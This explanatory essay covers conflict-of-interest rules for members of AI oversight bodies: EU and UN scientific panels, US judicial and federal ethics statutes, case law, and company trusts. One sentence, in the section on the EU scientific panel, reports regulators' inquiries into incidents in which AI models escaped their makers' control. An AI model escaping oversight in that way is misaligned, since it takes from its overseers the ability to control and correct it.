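# What should disqualify someone from sitting on an AI oversight body

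## What oversight bodies do and how a member can be kept out

An AI oversight body is a regulator, licensing board, scientific panel, advisory board or company trust that judges AI systems, their makers or the rules for them. It needs members who understand the technology, but most people who do have worked for an AI company, taken a grant from someone with a stake in the field, or argued in public about how dangerous AI is. Courts, government departments and medical panels faced the same difficulty long before AI companies existed, so their rules on who may sit, and on which matters, are the natural place to start.

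Suppose a government is filling a seat on a board that licenses advanced AI models. One candidate spent six years as a researcher at an AI company and still holds shares in it. Her husband works for a rival company. Two years ago she signed a public letter calling for a halt to AI development. She knows more than anyone else on the shortlist about how companies train and test these models.

In a partly similar case in April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests new models and deals with the companies that make them. The appointment fell through, and reports differ on how. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department settled on another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still in the onboarding process.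 The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. According to the Post, officials were uneasy about his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter fight with the administration.

### Three grounds for an objection

People who object to a candidate like the one above tend to run several complaints together. Three different things are wrong, if anything is.

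A *financial interest* is anything through which a decision could change the wealth or income of the member or their close family. The candidate's shares are an obvious example. Any stock her husband holds in his employer also counts, and so does his pay if the board's decisions could affect it.

A *relational tie* is a link of employment, family, patronage or membership to someone affected by the decision, whether or not money changes hands. She has two, her old job and her marriage. Both would remain even if the couple sold all their shares, and she would still be judging the work of former colleagues and the products of the firm where her husband hopes to be promoted.

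A *stated view* is an opinion the member has expressed on a question the body may have to decide. She expressed one by signing the letter. She would also have a relational tie if she had joined the organisation that circulated it.

The concern about her signing the letter is prejudgment rather than financial gain. Prejudgment means that she has decided a matter before hearing the evidence on it. A closed mind is worse, because her view is then so fixed that no evidence or argument could change it. She can sell her shares in an afternoon, but she can't reasonably be asked to leave her husband, and she can't undo having signed the letter.

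### Four kinds of work

How much any of this matters depends on what the member's job is. Adjudication is deciding a case about a named party, such as whether a company gets a licence or pays a fine. Rulemaking is setting general rules for a whole class of parties. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission does both. It can fine a single provider (the Act's term for a company or other body that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market), and it writes guidelines for providers in general.

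A third function is scientific advice, in which the adviser assesses evidence and someone else decides what to do about it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, has this role. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how the panel must balance governments' desire for assessments attuned to political realities with scientists' need to be free from political influence in order to be credible.

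Lastly, some members are there to represent an interest group. The AI Act provides for an advisory forum with places for industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. An industry member of such a forum needs ties to industry to be useful.

Disputes arise when nobody has settled what a seat is for. In June 2026 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen picked Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the engineering company Siemens, to advise on industrial applications of AI. Critics called the choice a conflict of interest, as Haeck (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*. Snabe's post at Siemens qualifies him if his role is to tell the Commission what manufacturers want, but it is a reason to object to him if the Commission wants neutral advice about what to do for manufacturers.

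Several bodies don't fit a single category. Ireland's AI Office, whose chairwoman and board the government appointed in August 2026, co-ordinates how the state implements the EU rules, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). This is administration, which falls between general policy and individual cases. The American centre that Burns was to lead gives technical assessments, which resemble scientific advice, but each one concerns a named company's product and can hurt that company much as a ruling would.

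Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the company's board and advises its leadership on decisions about risk and social impact, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). All of the trust's work concerns Anthropic, so a trustee with a tie to the company has a tie to every item on the agenda. That tie may be a future job. Tino Cuéllar, who became a trustee in January 2026, stepped down to take a job at the company, according to Anthropic.

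A body can lack independence even if none of its members has a conflict of interest, because rules about members' shares and spouses don't prevent pressure from the government. By November 2026 the American centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

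### What a body can do about it

Keeping the candidate off the board is only one of the things a government could do with her. From strictest to mildest, the responses are these:

1. A bar makes her ineligible for the seat altogether.
2. Divestment lets her take the seat once she has sold the shares.
3. Recusal lets her keep the seat but makes her stand aside from particular matters, such as her old company's licence application.
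4. A waiver with conditions gives her official permission to take part in spite of a declared conflict, within set limits, for instance that she may answer technical questions but not vote.
5. Disclosure requires a declaration of interests, a written list of her interests and ties, published or confidential, and otherwise leaves her free to act.
6. Balancing the membership accepts her as she is and appoints other people whose interests or views pull the other way.

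Some of these measures address only one kind of objection. Divestment, for example, does not address the letter. Recusal works when the conflict affects only a few of the body's decisions. On a body like Anthropic's trust, where every decision concerns the same company, recusal would leave a conflicted member with nothing to do.

The chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, planned to keep that post while taking a role at Anthropic. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to a minister about this and asked whether the government would ever find a conflict "too significant to be managed through recusal" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

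### A situation and not a misdeed

Much of the usual vocabulary for conflicts of interest comes from medicine. *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson in the New England Journal of Medicine, sets out the central distinction between primary and secondary interests. A primary interest is what a person's professional duty is meant to serve, such as the patient's health for a doctor or a sound decision on the licence for a member of a licensing board. A secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain or protect, such as income, advancement or a friend's career. Thompson defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgment about the primary one.

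Most secondary interests are respectable, such as a researcher's desire for a career or a parent's desire for money for their children. Financial interests are no worse than the others. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a National Academies chapter that builds on Thompson's work, explains that policies concentrate on money for the practical reason that an outsider can count it, unlike ambition or affection.

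According to the chapter, a conflict of interest is a set of circumstances, and it exists whether or not the person yields to it. The candidate therefore has a conflict as soon as she takes her seat. If she later votes for her old company to raise its share price, that is a separate offense, a kind of corruption, and the body needs to investigate and penalize it. Conflict rules apply before any wrongdoing, so applying them to someone is not an accusation. A candidate who says she would never let her shares affect her vote may be right and still have a conflict.

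The National Academies give two reasons for not examining a member's motives, even if she says they are honest. Outsiders can almost never establish them, because an expert's work consists of many small judgments, each with many considerations behind it. A serious attempt would also be slow and would pry into private lives. The proposal to ignore her interests and check whether her decisions are correct has problems too. Many of the people a decision affects can't check it, and those who can may not manage it until the harm is done. Plenty of decisions are also close calls with decent reasons on both sides, where the public has little to go on except who made the decision.

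Conflicts also vary in severity, which the National Academies judge by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. The potential harm rises with the importance of the primary interest and the number of people affected, and falls if someone independent reviews the decision.

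A candidate who owns shares in her old company scores badly on nearly every criterion if she is one of three people deciding on its licence, with no appeal. With the same shares, she could do much less damage as one of forty scientists drafting a report that outsiders will review line by line. But a report that many governments rely on has wider effects than one licence, so the function of the seat doesn't by itself settle whether she should be disqualified.

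### Accuracy and trust

Rules on conflicts of interest are meant to keep decisions based on the right considerations and to give the public reason to trust those decisions. A rule that serves one purpose usually serves the other, so it is easy to forget that the two are separate.

A board's decisions can be accurate without being trusted, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the candidate keeps her shares in her old company, votes to license its model, and is right about how safe it is. A competitor whose application the board refused the same week will not believe her, and neither will most newspaper readers, so the board loses trust despite making an accurate decision. Real panels run the same risk. In September 2026, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" on its AI panel after Byline Times reported the panel's links to donors who had financed AI companies (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts'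 of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). Such an acknowledgement can reduce trust in a panel even if the conflicts did not affect its findings.

If the government bars everyone who has ever worked for an AI company, the board will look free of conflicts of interest but may have nobody who can tell when a company's safety tests are too easy. In that case, it will make worse decisions that people trust more. Disclosure can also backfire. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* cites research in which advisers who had declared an interest felt free to give more biased advice because they had warned their listeners, and other work in which listeners felt pressured to follow the advice. Publishing a list of shareholdings may therefore reassure the public while making the advice worse.

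### The reasonable observer

If trust affects who can serve, someone has to decide whose distrust counts, because a losing party will nearly always claim to see bias. Under the reasonable-observer test, courts consider whether an informed, fair-minded outsider would see a real possibility of bias.

The American version is section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*. Subsection (a) requires a judge to step aside from "any proceeding in which his impartiality might reasonably be questioned". Subsection (b) adds specific grounds that disqualify a judge regardless of what an observer would think. The section binds only federal judges, so it would not govern a licensing board, but it shows how differently a strict code can treat the candidate's three problems.

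If she were a judge and her old company came before her, she would be disqualified, because the section counts ownership of any interest in a party, "however small", except shares inside a mutual fund that the judge doesn't help to manage. If the rival company came before her, she would be disqualified if her husband owned its stock or served as an officer or director. If he were an ordinary employee without stock, she would be disqualified under the list only if the outcome could substantially affect some interest of his. No item on the list covers the letter. The nearest applies to a judge who, in an earlier government job, expressed an opinion on the merits of the particular case, and a call to halt AI development is not about a particular case. An objection to the letter would probably have to rest on subsection (a). The parties may waive an objection that arises only under (a), after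 full disclosure on the record, but may never waive one under (b).

The American test is a weak check when judges apply it to themselves, because the person under suspicion decides what a reasonable outsider would think. Justice Antonin Scalia had been duck hunting with Vice President Dick Cheney but refused to step aside from a case involving Cheney, saying he did not believe anyone could reasonably question his impartiality. *Duck Hunting, Deliberating, and Disqualification*, a law-review note, treats the episode as evidence of the flaws in section 455(a).

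The British version comes from the House of Lords in *Magill v. Porter* (2001), also known as Porter v Magill. John Magill was an auditor, so the case is closer to a regulator's work than most law about judges. He was investigating the City of Westminster's sale of council homes at a discount under its leader, Shirley Porter. *Impartiality and independence* (Oxford University Press) puts the cost of the discounts to the city at £31 million. In January 1994, well before he had finished, Magill announced provisional findings against Porter and others at a televised press conference. He used florid language and appeared beside a stack of ring binders bearing his firm's name, with a security guard apparently guarding them. Porter argued that the press conference showed bias.

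Lord Hope's test was whether a fair-minded outsider who knew the facts would conclude, after weighing them, that there was "a real possibility that the tribunal was biased". Under an earlier test, the court had judged the question from its own point of view. Magill passed the new test. Lord Hope said the press conference was a mistake and an exercise in self-promotion, but Magill had stressed that the findings were provisional, and he later cleared three people whom he had provisionally been minded to find guilty of wilful misconduct. A casual viewer of the evening news might have suspected bias, but an informed observer would have taken these facts into account.

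Lord Hope also gave no weight to Magill's own assurances that he was unbiased, roughly the opposite of what happened in the Cheney case. He gave little more weight to the complainant's fears, which help a court decide whether to look into a complaint but must then be justified by the facts. A later ruling, summarised in New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008), added that the observer is neither complacent nor unduly suspicious. The test applies well beyond the higher courts, and Cooper (2007), in *When not to sit*, treats it as the key test for tribunal members.

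The American test is met if somebody could reasonably raise the question, while the British test depends on what the observer would conclude after looking into it, which appears harder for an objector to satisfy. Under both, the result depends heavily on how much the observer knows. An observer familiar with the AI field knows that most qualified people have worked in it and would not be shocked by six years at a company, but would wonder why a candidate still held shares that anyone can sell.

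## What AI oversight bodies now require of their members

The rules of existing AI oversight bodies are much shorter than section 455 and mostly concern jobs and money. The table compares five kinds of seat: two on scientific panels, two on federal advisory committees under American law, and one at a company.

| Seat | Money | Ties | Views | Publication of declarations | Power to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
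| EU scientific panel | Declare investments above €10,000 or 5% of votes | No job or contract with a provider during the term; declare posts from the past five years and relevant family interests | Declare testimony for an organisation and posts that involved defending an opinion | Yes, during membership | European Commission |
| UN scientific panel | Disclose conflicts | Disclose conflicts; no UN staff; at most two members per affiliation | No rule | No duty to publish | No procedure in the founding resolution |
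| US committee member serving as a special government employee | Stay out of matters affecting own finances, unless the agency grants a waiver | Same rule for the finances of a spouse, minor child or employer | Committee must be balanced as a whole | Usually confidential | Appointing agency |
| US committee member serving as a representative | Conflict-of-interest statute does not apply | The tie is the reason for the seat | Committee must be balanced as a whole | No declaration under the statute | Appointing agency |
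| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (terms announced in 2023) | Trustees must be financially disinterested | None announced | None announced | None announced | Trustees elect trustees to one-year terms |

### The EU scientific panel

The EU panel has the most detailed rules of the five. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those that power chatbots. Under *Article 68* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, experts must know the field, be independent of any provider, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Members may not take instructions from anyone. Each must publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must set up procedures to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest".

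Article 68 doesn't define independence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) added a definition in March 2025. The regulation caps the panel at 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. Its Article 10 bars members from being employed by a provider, or having a contractual relationship with one, at any time during their term.

That ban covers only ties "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Without this qualification, it would exclude many people. Under the Act, a provider can be a public body and can give its model away, so a university that releases a language model under its own name may well be a provider, and its professors would be excluded. So would anyone who pays for a chatbot, because they have a contract with a provider. The qualification presumably allows both groups to serve, and it may also allow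 the Commission to decide that some paid work for a company is harmless.

The ban does not mention shareholdings, past jobs or opinions. The regulation reaches them only through the declaration, in which experts must list any interest that could compromise their independence or that others could reasonably see as doing so. The form is attached to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). It asks about:

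- jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and legal work in the past five years for organisations with an interest in the panel's field
- involvement in such an organisation's decisions, or a vote on its scientific advisory body, over the same period
- research support in those five years, whether it went to the expert or to the expert's institution
- current investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or carrying at least 5% of its votes
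- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect
- testimony or expert opinions given for an organisation in regulatory, legislative or court proceedings, and any position in which the expert represented interests or defended an opinion
- relevant interests of a spouse or registered partner, children and parents

A final question asks for anything else that could seem to undermine the expert's independence.

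The candidate from the licensing board could therefore join this panel. She no longer works for an AI company, so the ban doesn't apply to her. She would have to declare her husband's job at the rival firm, her old job if she left it within the past five years, and her shares if they were worth more than €10,000. A federal judge in the United States, by contrast, would have to leave a case over a single share. Only the final question might cover her letter, because the question about opinions concerns people who held an office or position, and she signed as a private individual.

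According to the guidance that comes with the form, answering "yes" to a question does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials decide whether the declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they must either refuse the appointment or restrict it, for example by keeping the member out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes. Anyone who declines to fill in the form is ineligible. The Commission publishes the declarations of the experts it appoints, but only while they are members, and it takes steps to keep the forms out of search results.

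The panel's rules are looser after appointment. A member who takes a job at an AI company during the term will normally have broken Article 10, but the AI Office can choose whether to dismiss that person. If it does, the Commission appoints a replacement, normally from a reserve list of qualified applicants.

### Eliminating conflicts or managing them

Before the Commission wrote these rules, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, argued for much stricter ones. Its 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, takes its main claim from David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

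ICCL gave two main reasons. The first was that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, so officials could not keep track of every conflict. The second was the legal risk that providers could overturn decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial. ICCL pointed to a case that March in which a drug company, D&A Pharma, had successfully made such a challenge. The second reason seems to me harder to answer, since it doesn't depend on how many academics the companies have influenced.

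ICCL's letter is less convincing about whether there are enough impartial experts. ICCL quoted an American official's remark that truly neutral academic experts are becoming rare, but told the Commission that it "will not find it difficult" to assemble an excellent and impartial panel. Its reason was that European governments themselves fund plenty of good academics. It suggested that if there still weren't enough, experts with conflicts could go to the Act's advisory forum instead.

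The Commission's first draft came close to this position. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (November 2024) quotes a clause under which experts "shall not have financial or other interests in a provider". The draft also listed "absence of conflict of interest" among the selection criteria. ICCL wanted it to state as well that a conflict in the declaration makes an expert ineligible. ICCL also found it inconsistent that the draft told officials to consider possible conflicts when assigning tasks, since this would be pointless if nobody on the panel had any.

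The Commission removed the inconsistency by doing the opposite of what ICCL wanted. The final regulation omits both the ban on financial interests and the "absence of conflict" criterion, and it keeps the instruction to weigh conflicts when assigning tasks. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a guide artificialintelligenceact.eu published after the panel's appointment, still summarises the independence requirement as having no conflicts of interest with providers, which is closer to the draft than to the law.

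Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* supports the looser rule, arguing that the best people in the field often have some contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to probe models for weaknesses. It would accept such contact if a decent number of members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. The regulation only partly follows this argument. An expert must declare a company grant that ended before their term, but a current contract to test a provider's models would ordinarily disqualify them.

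The European Commission appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in academia, and the rest work in civil society, independent research or organisations linked to the public sector, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The members include Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, so a recent job at an AI company does not disqualify a candidate.

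Such ties matter more now that the panel's work involves individual companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, after a special meeting in October 2026, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped their makers' control. This work is much closer to adjudication than general scientific advice is. The Commission, which assigns tasks in consultation with the panel's chair, decides whether a member should work on questions to a former employer.

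### The UN scientific panel

The UN's panel has 40 members and a much shorter set of rules. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, as part of their nomination and to keep the information up to date if appointed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve.

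Screening takes place mostly before appointment. More than 2,600 people answered an open call for the UN's Scientific Panel on AI in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Their terms run until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

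The resolution does not specify what should happen to a disclosure after a candidate makes it. It assigns nobody to review updates and has no rules on recusal, publishing disclosures, or removing members. It also doesn't forbid working for an AI company, and its limit on shared affiliations would allow two people from the same company. The Council on Foreign Relations counted four members whose main jobs were at large American technology firms. It attributed the gaps to politics, saying governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, a plenary of member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy.

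The UN panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues (2026), all at Umeå University in Sweden, objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that readers could not judge the panel's independence, because the report named its funders but contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They added that this was not evidence of capture.

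Tucker and colleagues compare the UN's AI panel with other scientific bodies, which vary in how much they publish. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The AI panel would therefore not be unusual merely for keeping declarations secret, but its founding rules don't provide for a committee to review them, so outsiders have only the members' word to rely on. Tucker and colleagues asked for published declarations and a standing committee with recusal rules.

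They also complained that the report gave much more space to advanced models and catastrophic risk than to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause, an emphasis that matched the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. Declaring shares or jobs would not resolve this complaint. The researchers did not question those members' integrity, but they wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen and ranked its topics, so that readers could tell whether the emphasis was a considered judgement or a result of who happened to be on the panel. Dignum declared that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

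The UN's acknowledgement of "conflicts" that September, which Ahmed reported, is still some way short of the itemised declarations that the Umeå researchers wanted.

### Members chosen because they have an interest

A tie to industry can be a qualification for sitting on the AI Act's advisory forum. The forum has 174 members, according to Global Relay's *EU appoints members to AI Act scientific and advisory groups*. In November 2026 they elected one commercial and one non-commercial co-chair, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The non-commercial co-chair, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, works for the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights. The commercial co-chair, Catarina Nunes Santos, is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells an AI system for predictive analytics. Her job would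 almost certainly keep her off the scientific panel, but on the forum she openly represents the commercial side.

The UN has a similar pair of bodies. According to Common Dreams, in the same month that the scientific panel presented its report, the UN and its telecommunications agency convened an AI for Good Global Commission, whose co-chairs include Salesforce's chief executive and whose members include Amazon's. A reader who confuses the two bodies could easily mistake industry's opinion for a scientific finding.

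American law distinguishes between members who serve as special government employees and those who serve as representatives. Special government employees work for the government temporarily, for no more than 130 days in a year, and give their own best judgement. The federal conflict-of-interest statute, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for them to take part in a matter that affects their own finances, unless an exemption or waiver applies. Representatives speak for an outside group, such as an industry or a trade union, and are not government employees. Section 208 doesn't apply to them because nobody expects them to be neutral.

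The arrangement depends on agencies using the right label, but they have an incentive to call an expert a representative because they then don't have to examine that person's finances. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that some agencies had appointed members as representatives even though the agencies wanted their independent expert advice. The committee then appears to give neutral advice, although nobody has checked its members for conflicts of interest.

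The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees to be fairly balanced in the points of view they represent, but it doesn't exclude anyone for holding a view. An agency could appoint the candidate who signed the letter as long as it also appointed people who disagreed with her.

The best-known American AI body with industry members lasted less than a year. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. The 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, along with civil rights leaders, academics and public officials. The board produced a framework of voluntary responsibilities that November. In January 2025 the new administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees,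 which also ended the board.

Staff of the American centre that tests models are federal employees, so section 208 applies to them without any special AI rule. The statute covers many interests, including shares, that the EU's employment ban leaves to declarations, but it excludes people from particular matters rather than making them ineligible for the job.

The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after its 2023 AI summit, gives its chair, advisers and company reviewers separate roles. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, is the chair. An expert panel advises him under published principles and procedures, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Governments and international organisations nominated the panel's members, so ties to governments are part of its design. For the first full report, in January 2025, companies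 including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft commented as outside reviewers. This let the writers use the companies' knowledge without giving the companies control of the text.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one. Few experts are acceptable to many governments, and a rule that covers only ties to companies will not identify members who sit on more than one oversight body.

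### Company bodies

Companies write their own rules for the bodies that oversee them, and the public versions tend to be brief. In September 2023, Anthropic said the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust would be financially disinterested, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

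A requirement to be financially disinterested is easier to apply to shares than to a future salary. Section 208 covers both. A federal employee who is negotiating for a job with a company must stay out of matters that affect its finances. Anthropic's 2023 announcement had no equivalent rule, though one would help when a trustee takes a job at the company, as Cuéllar did in 2026. Since recusal does not help on this trust, the practical options would be to require a trustee to resign before job talks begin or to impose a waiting period afterwards.

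OpenAI has dealt with a different tie, between overseeing a company's safety and running its business. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member of its Safety and Security Committee when the committee began in May 2024. He left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. After that, the committee belonged to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and it had the power to halt a model's release. Kolter sat on the foundation's board but could only observe meetings of the company's board. Most of the foundation's other directors sat on both.

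## Financial interests

Of the three objections to the candidate for the licensing board, the one about her shares is the easiest to fix and the one the law treats most strictly. These facts are related, because she can sell her stock in the AI company and still bring the board the knowledge it needs from her six years working there. Money is also easier for an outsider to measure than ambition or affection, as the National Academies pointed out.

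### Judges and boards with money at stake

English common law once disqualified judges almost only for a direct financial interest. The best-known case is *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852). Dimes, a landowner, had fought a canal company for years over land on its route. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld orders in the company's favour while holding several thousand pounds' worth of its shares, and the House of Lords set his decree aside. Lord Campbell said nobody could suppose that the shares had influenced Lord Cottenham in the slightest, but that the rule against judging one's own cause was too important to allow an exception. The Lords then examined the dispute themselves and ruled for the company.

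The US Supreme Court dealt with a much smaller sum in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). The mayor of the village of North College Hill tried people without a jury for breaking Ohio's Prohibition law, and he personally received a fee only if he convicted them. He fined Tumey $100 for possessing alcohol and earned $12. The Court accepted that $12 would not sway some mayors, but its test was whether the arrangement might tempt an average person in the judge's seat. The Court also objected to the village keeping part of the fines, because the mayor was responsible for its finances. An AI regulator that funded itself from the fines it imposed would invite the same objection.

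*Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973) is closer to AI licensing because it concerned a professional board. Alabama's optometry board, made up entirely of optometrists in private practice, set out to revoke the licences of optometrists who worked for business corporations. These were nearly half of the optometrists practising in the state, and their patients would have had to go elsewhere, quite possibly to the board's members. The Supreme Court agreed with the lower court that this possible gain disqualified the board, although its members weren't paid for each revocation. A board staffed by employees of three AI companies would have much the same problem if it had to decide whether a fourth could release a model.

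Federal judges are now subject to the strictest version of the rule, section 455(b)(4), under which owning a single Anthropic share would disqualify a judge from the company's case. A judge who discovers a shareholding after spending substantial time on a case can usually sell the shares and continue with the case.

Disqualifying judges for a financial interest of any amount prevents arguments about how much is too much, and it causes the courts little trouble because another judge can normally take the case. A government with only four people who understand a new training method can't replace one of them as easily.

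### The American crime of acting on one's own finances

Section 208, which covers executive-branch officials, permits more than section 455 does, but a breach carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if wilful. Prosecutors seldom use it. By August 2026, TRAC Reports had listed two prosecutions under it for that fiscal year.

Officials commit the offence if they take part personally and substantially in a particular matter, knowing that it will have a direct and predictable effect on their own financial interests or on those of certain people close to them. Nearly every phrase in that definition narrows the ban. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains the phrases with examples. These involve meat packers and drug companies, but they carry over to AI fairly easily.

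Personal participation includes supervising a subordinate who does the work. Participation is substantial if it matters to the case, even if it doesn't decide the outcome, so giving advice can count. In one example, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating for fraudulent marketing. She may tell the investigators whether they have room to hire more staff, because that question is peripheral to the investigation, but she would break the law if she commented on the evidence.

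A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. A regulation for meat-packing plants qualifies, but a change to the safety rules for every employer in the country does not. By the same reasoning, a licence for one AI model and a rule for all developers of the most powerful models are both particular matters, but a discussion of how AI might affect economic growth is not. An official who owns a lot of AI stock can therefore help set the broadest policies, even though some of them may affect the stock's value more than any single licence.

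An effect is direct if a close causal link connects the decision to the money, and predictable if there is a real possibility of gain or loss. The amount doesn't matter at this stage. In another example, a government lawyer is working on a case against several companies, one of which employs the lawyer's spouse. The lawyer has no disqualifying interest if the spouse works in an unrelated division for a fixed salary, owns no stock and gets no profit-linked bonus, and nothing suggests that the case will affect the spouse's job. Whether section 208 applies to the candidate because of her husband's job depends on the same details. If his employer pays him partly in stock, she will probably have to stand aside from cases involving that employer.

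Section 208 covers the financial interests of the official and of the official's spouse, minor children and general partners. It also covers those of any organisation the official serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, and of anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a job. It does not cover the interests of parents, adult children or friends, though a separate regulation on impartiality may apply to them.

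An exception in the regulation lets special government employees on advisory committees work on a general matter that affects their outside employer only as one company among many. For example, a chemist from a drug company that is developing an AIDS vaccine may help to write standards for all AIDS vaccine trials. An AI company's employee could presumably help to write testing standards for the whole industry. But the exception doesn't cover stock in the employer, even though a salary may be worth far more. The distinction makes sense if the committee needs industry employees but doesn't need shareholders.

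### Three hundred Anthropic shares

Officials may also keep small holdings of publicly traded shares. The limits depend on the type of matter and apply to the combined holdings of the official, their spouse and their minor children. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit for matters about named parties from $5,000 to $15,000. The Code of Federal Regulations still used the $15,000 limit in June 2026.

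Suppose an adviser to a federal agency bought 300 Anthropic shares when the company went public on 19 November 2026. The offer price was $83, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, so he paid $24,900. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, which made his worth about $36,100. Neither he nor his family owns anything else that the agency's work could affect.

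| Matter | Limit | Shares worth $24,900 | Shares worth $36,100 | Before the shares were publicly traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own licence application | $15,000 in total | Must stand aside | Must stand aside | Must stand aside |
| A rival's application that would affect Anthropic | $25,000 in all affected companies | May take part | Must stand aside | Must stand aside |
| A rule for all developers of advanced models | $25,000 in one company and $50,000 in all | May take part | Must stand aside | Must stand aside |
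| Broad policy for the whole economy | None, because it is not a particular matter | May take part | May take part | May take part |

At the offer price, the adviser could help to write the rules for Anthropic and its competitors but could not work on Anthropic's own application. A rise of 34 cents a share would have taken his holding over $25,000 and barred him from the rulemaking too. The shares closed up 17% on the first day, making his holding worth about $29,100. They fell below the offer price within a week, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, and had recovered by early December. He would have been ineligible to work on the rule, then eligible, then ineligible again within about two weeks, without buying or selling anything.

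At the December price, he would need to sell 93 shares to rejoin the rulemaking and 176 to work on Anthropic's own application. The regulation suggests a standing order for a broker to sell whenever the holding exceeds the limit.

The exemptions cover only publicly traded shares, so before the flotation a single share would have kept him out of the first three matters in the table, unless he had a waiver or the decision would have had no direct and predictable effect on the share's value. Private shares may be excluded because they have no daily market price against which to check a holding. Many AI start-ups are still private, so an official with $500 in one can face tighter restrictions than an official with $14,000 in Anthropic. The regulation's list of securities does not include stock options, a common form of pay at start-ups, so the exemptions apparently wouldn't cover them even after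 a flotation.

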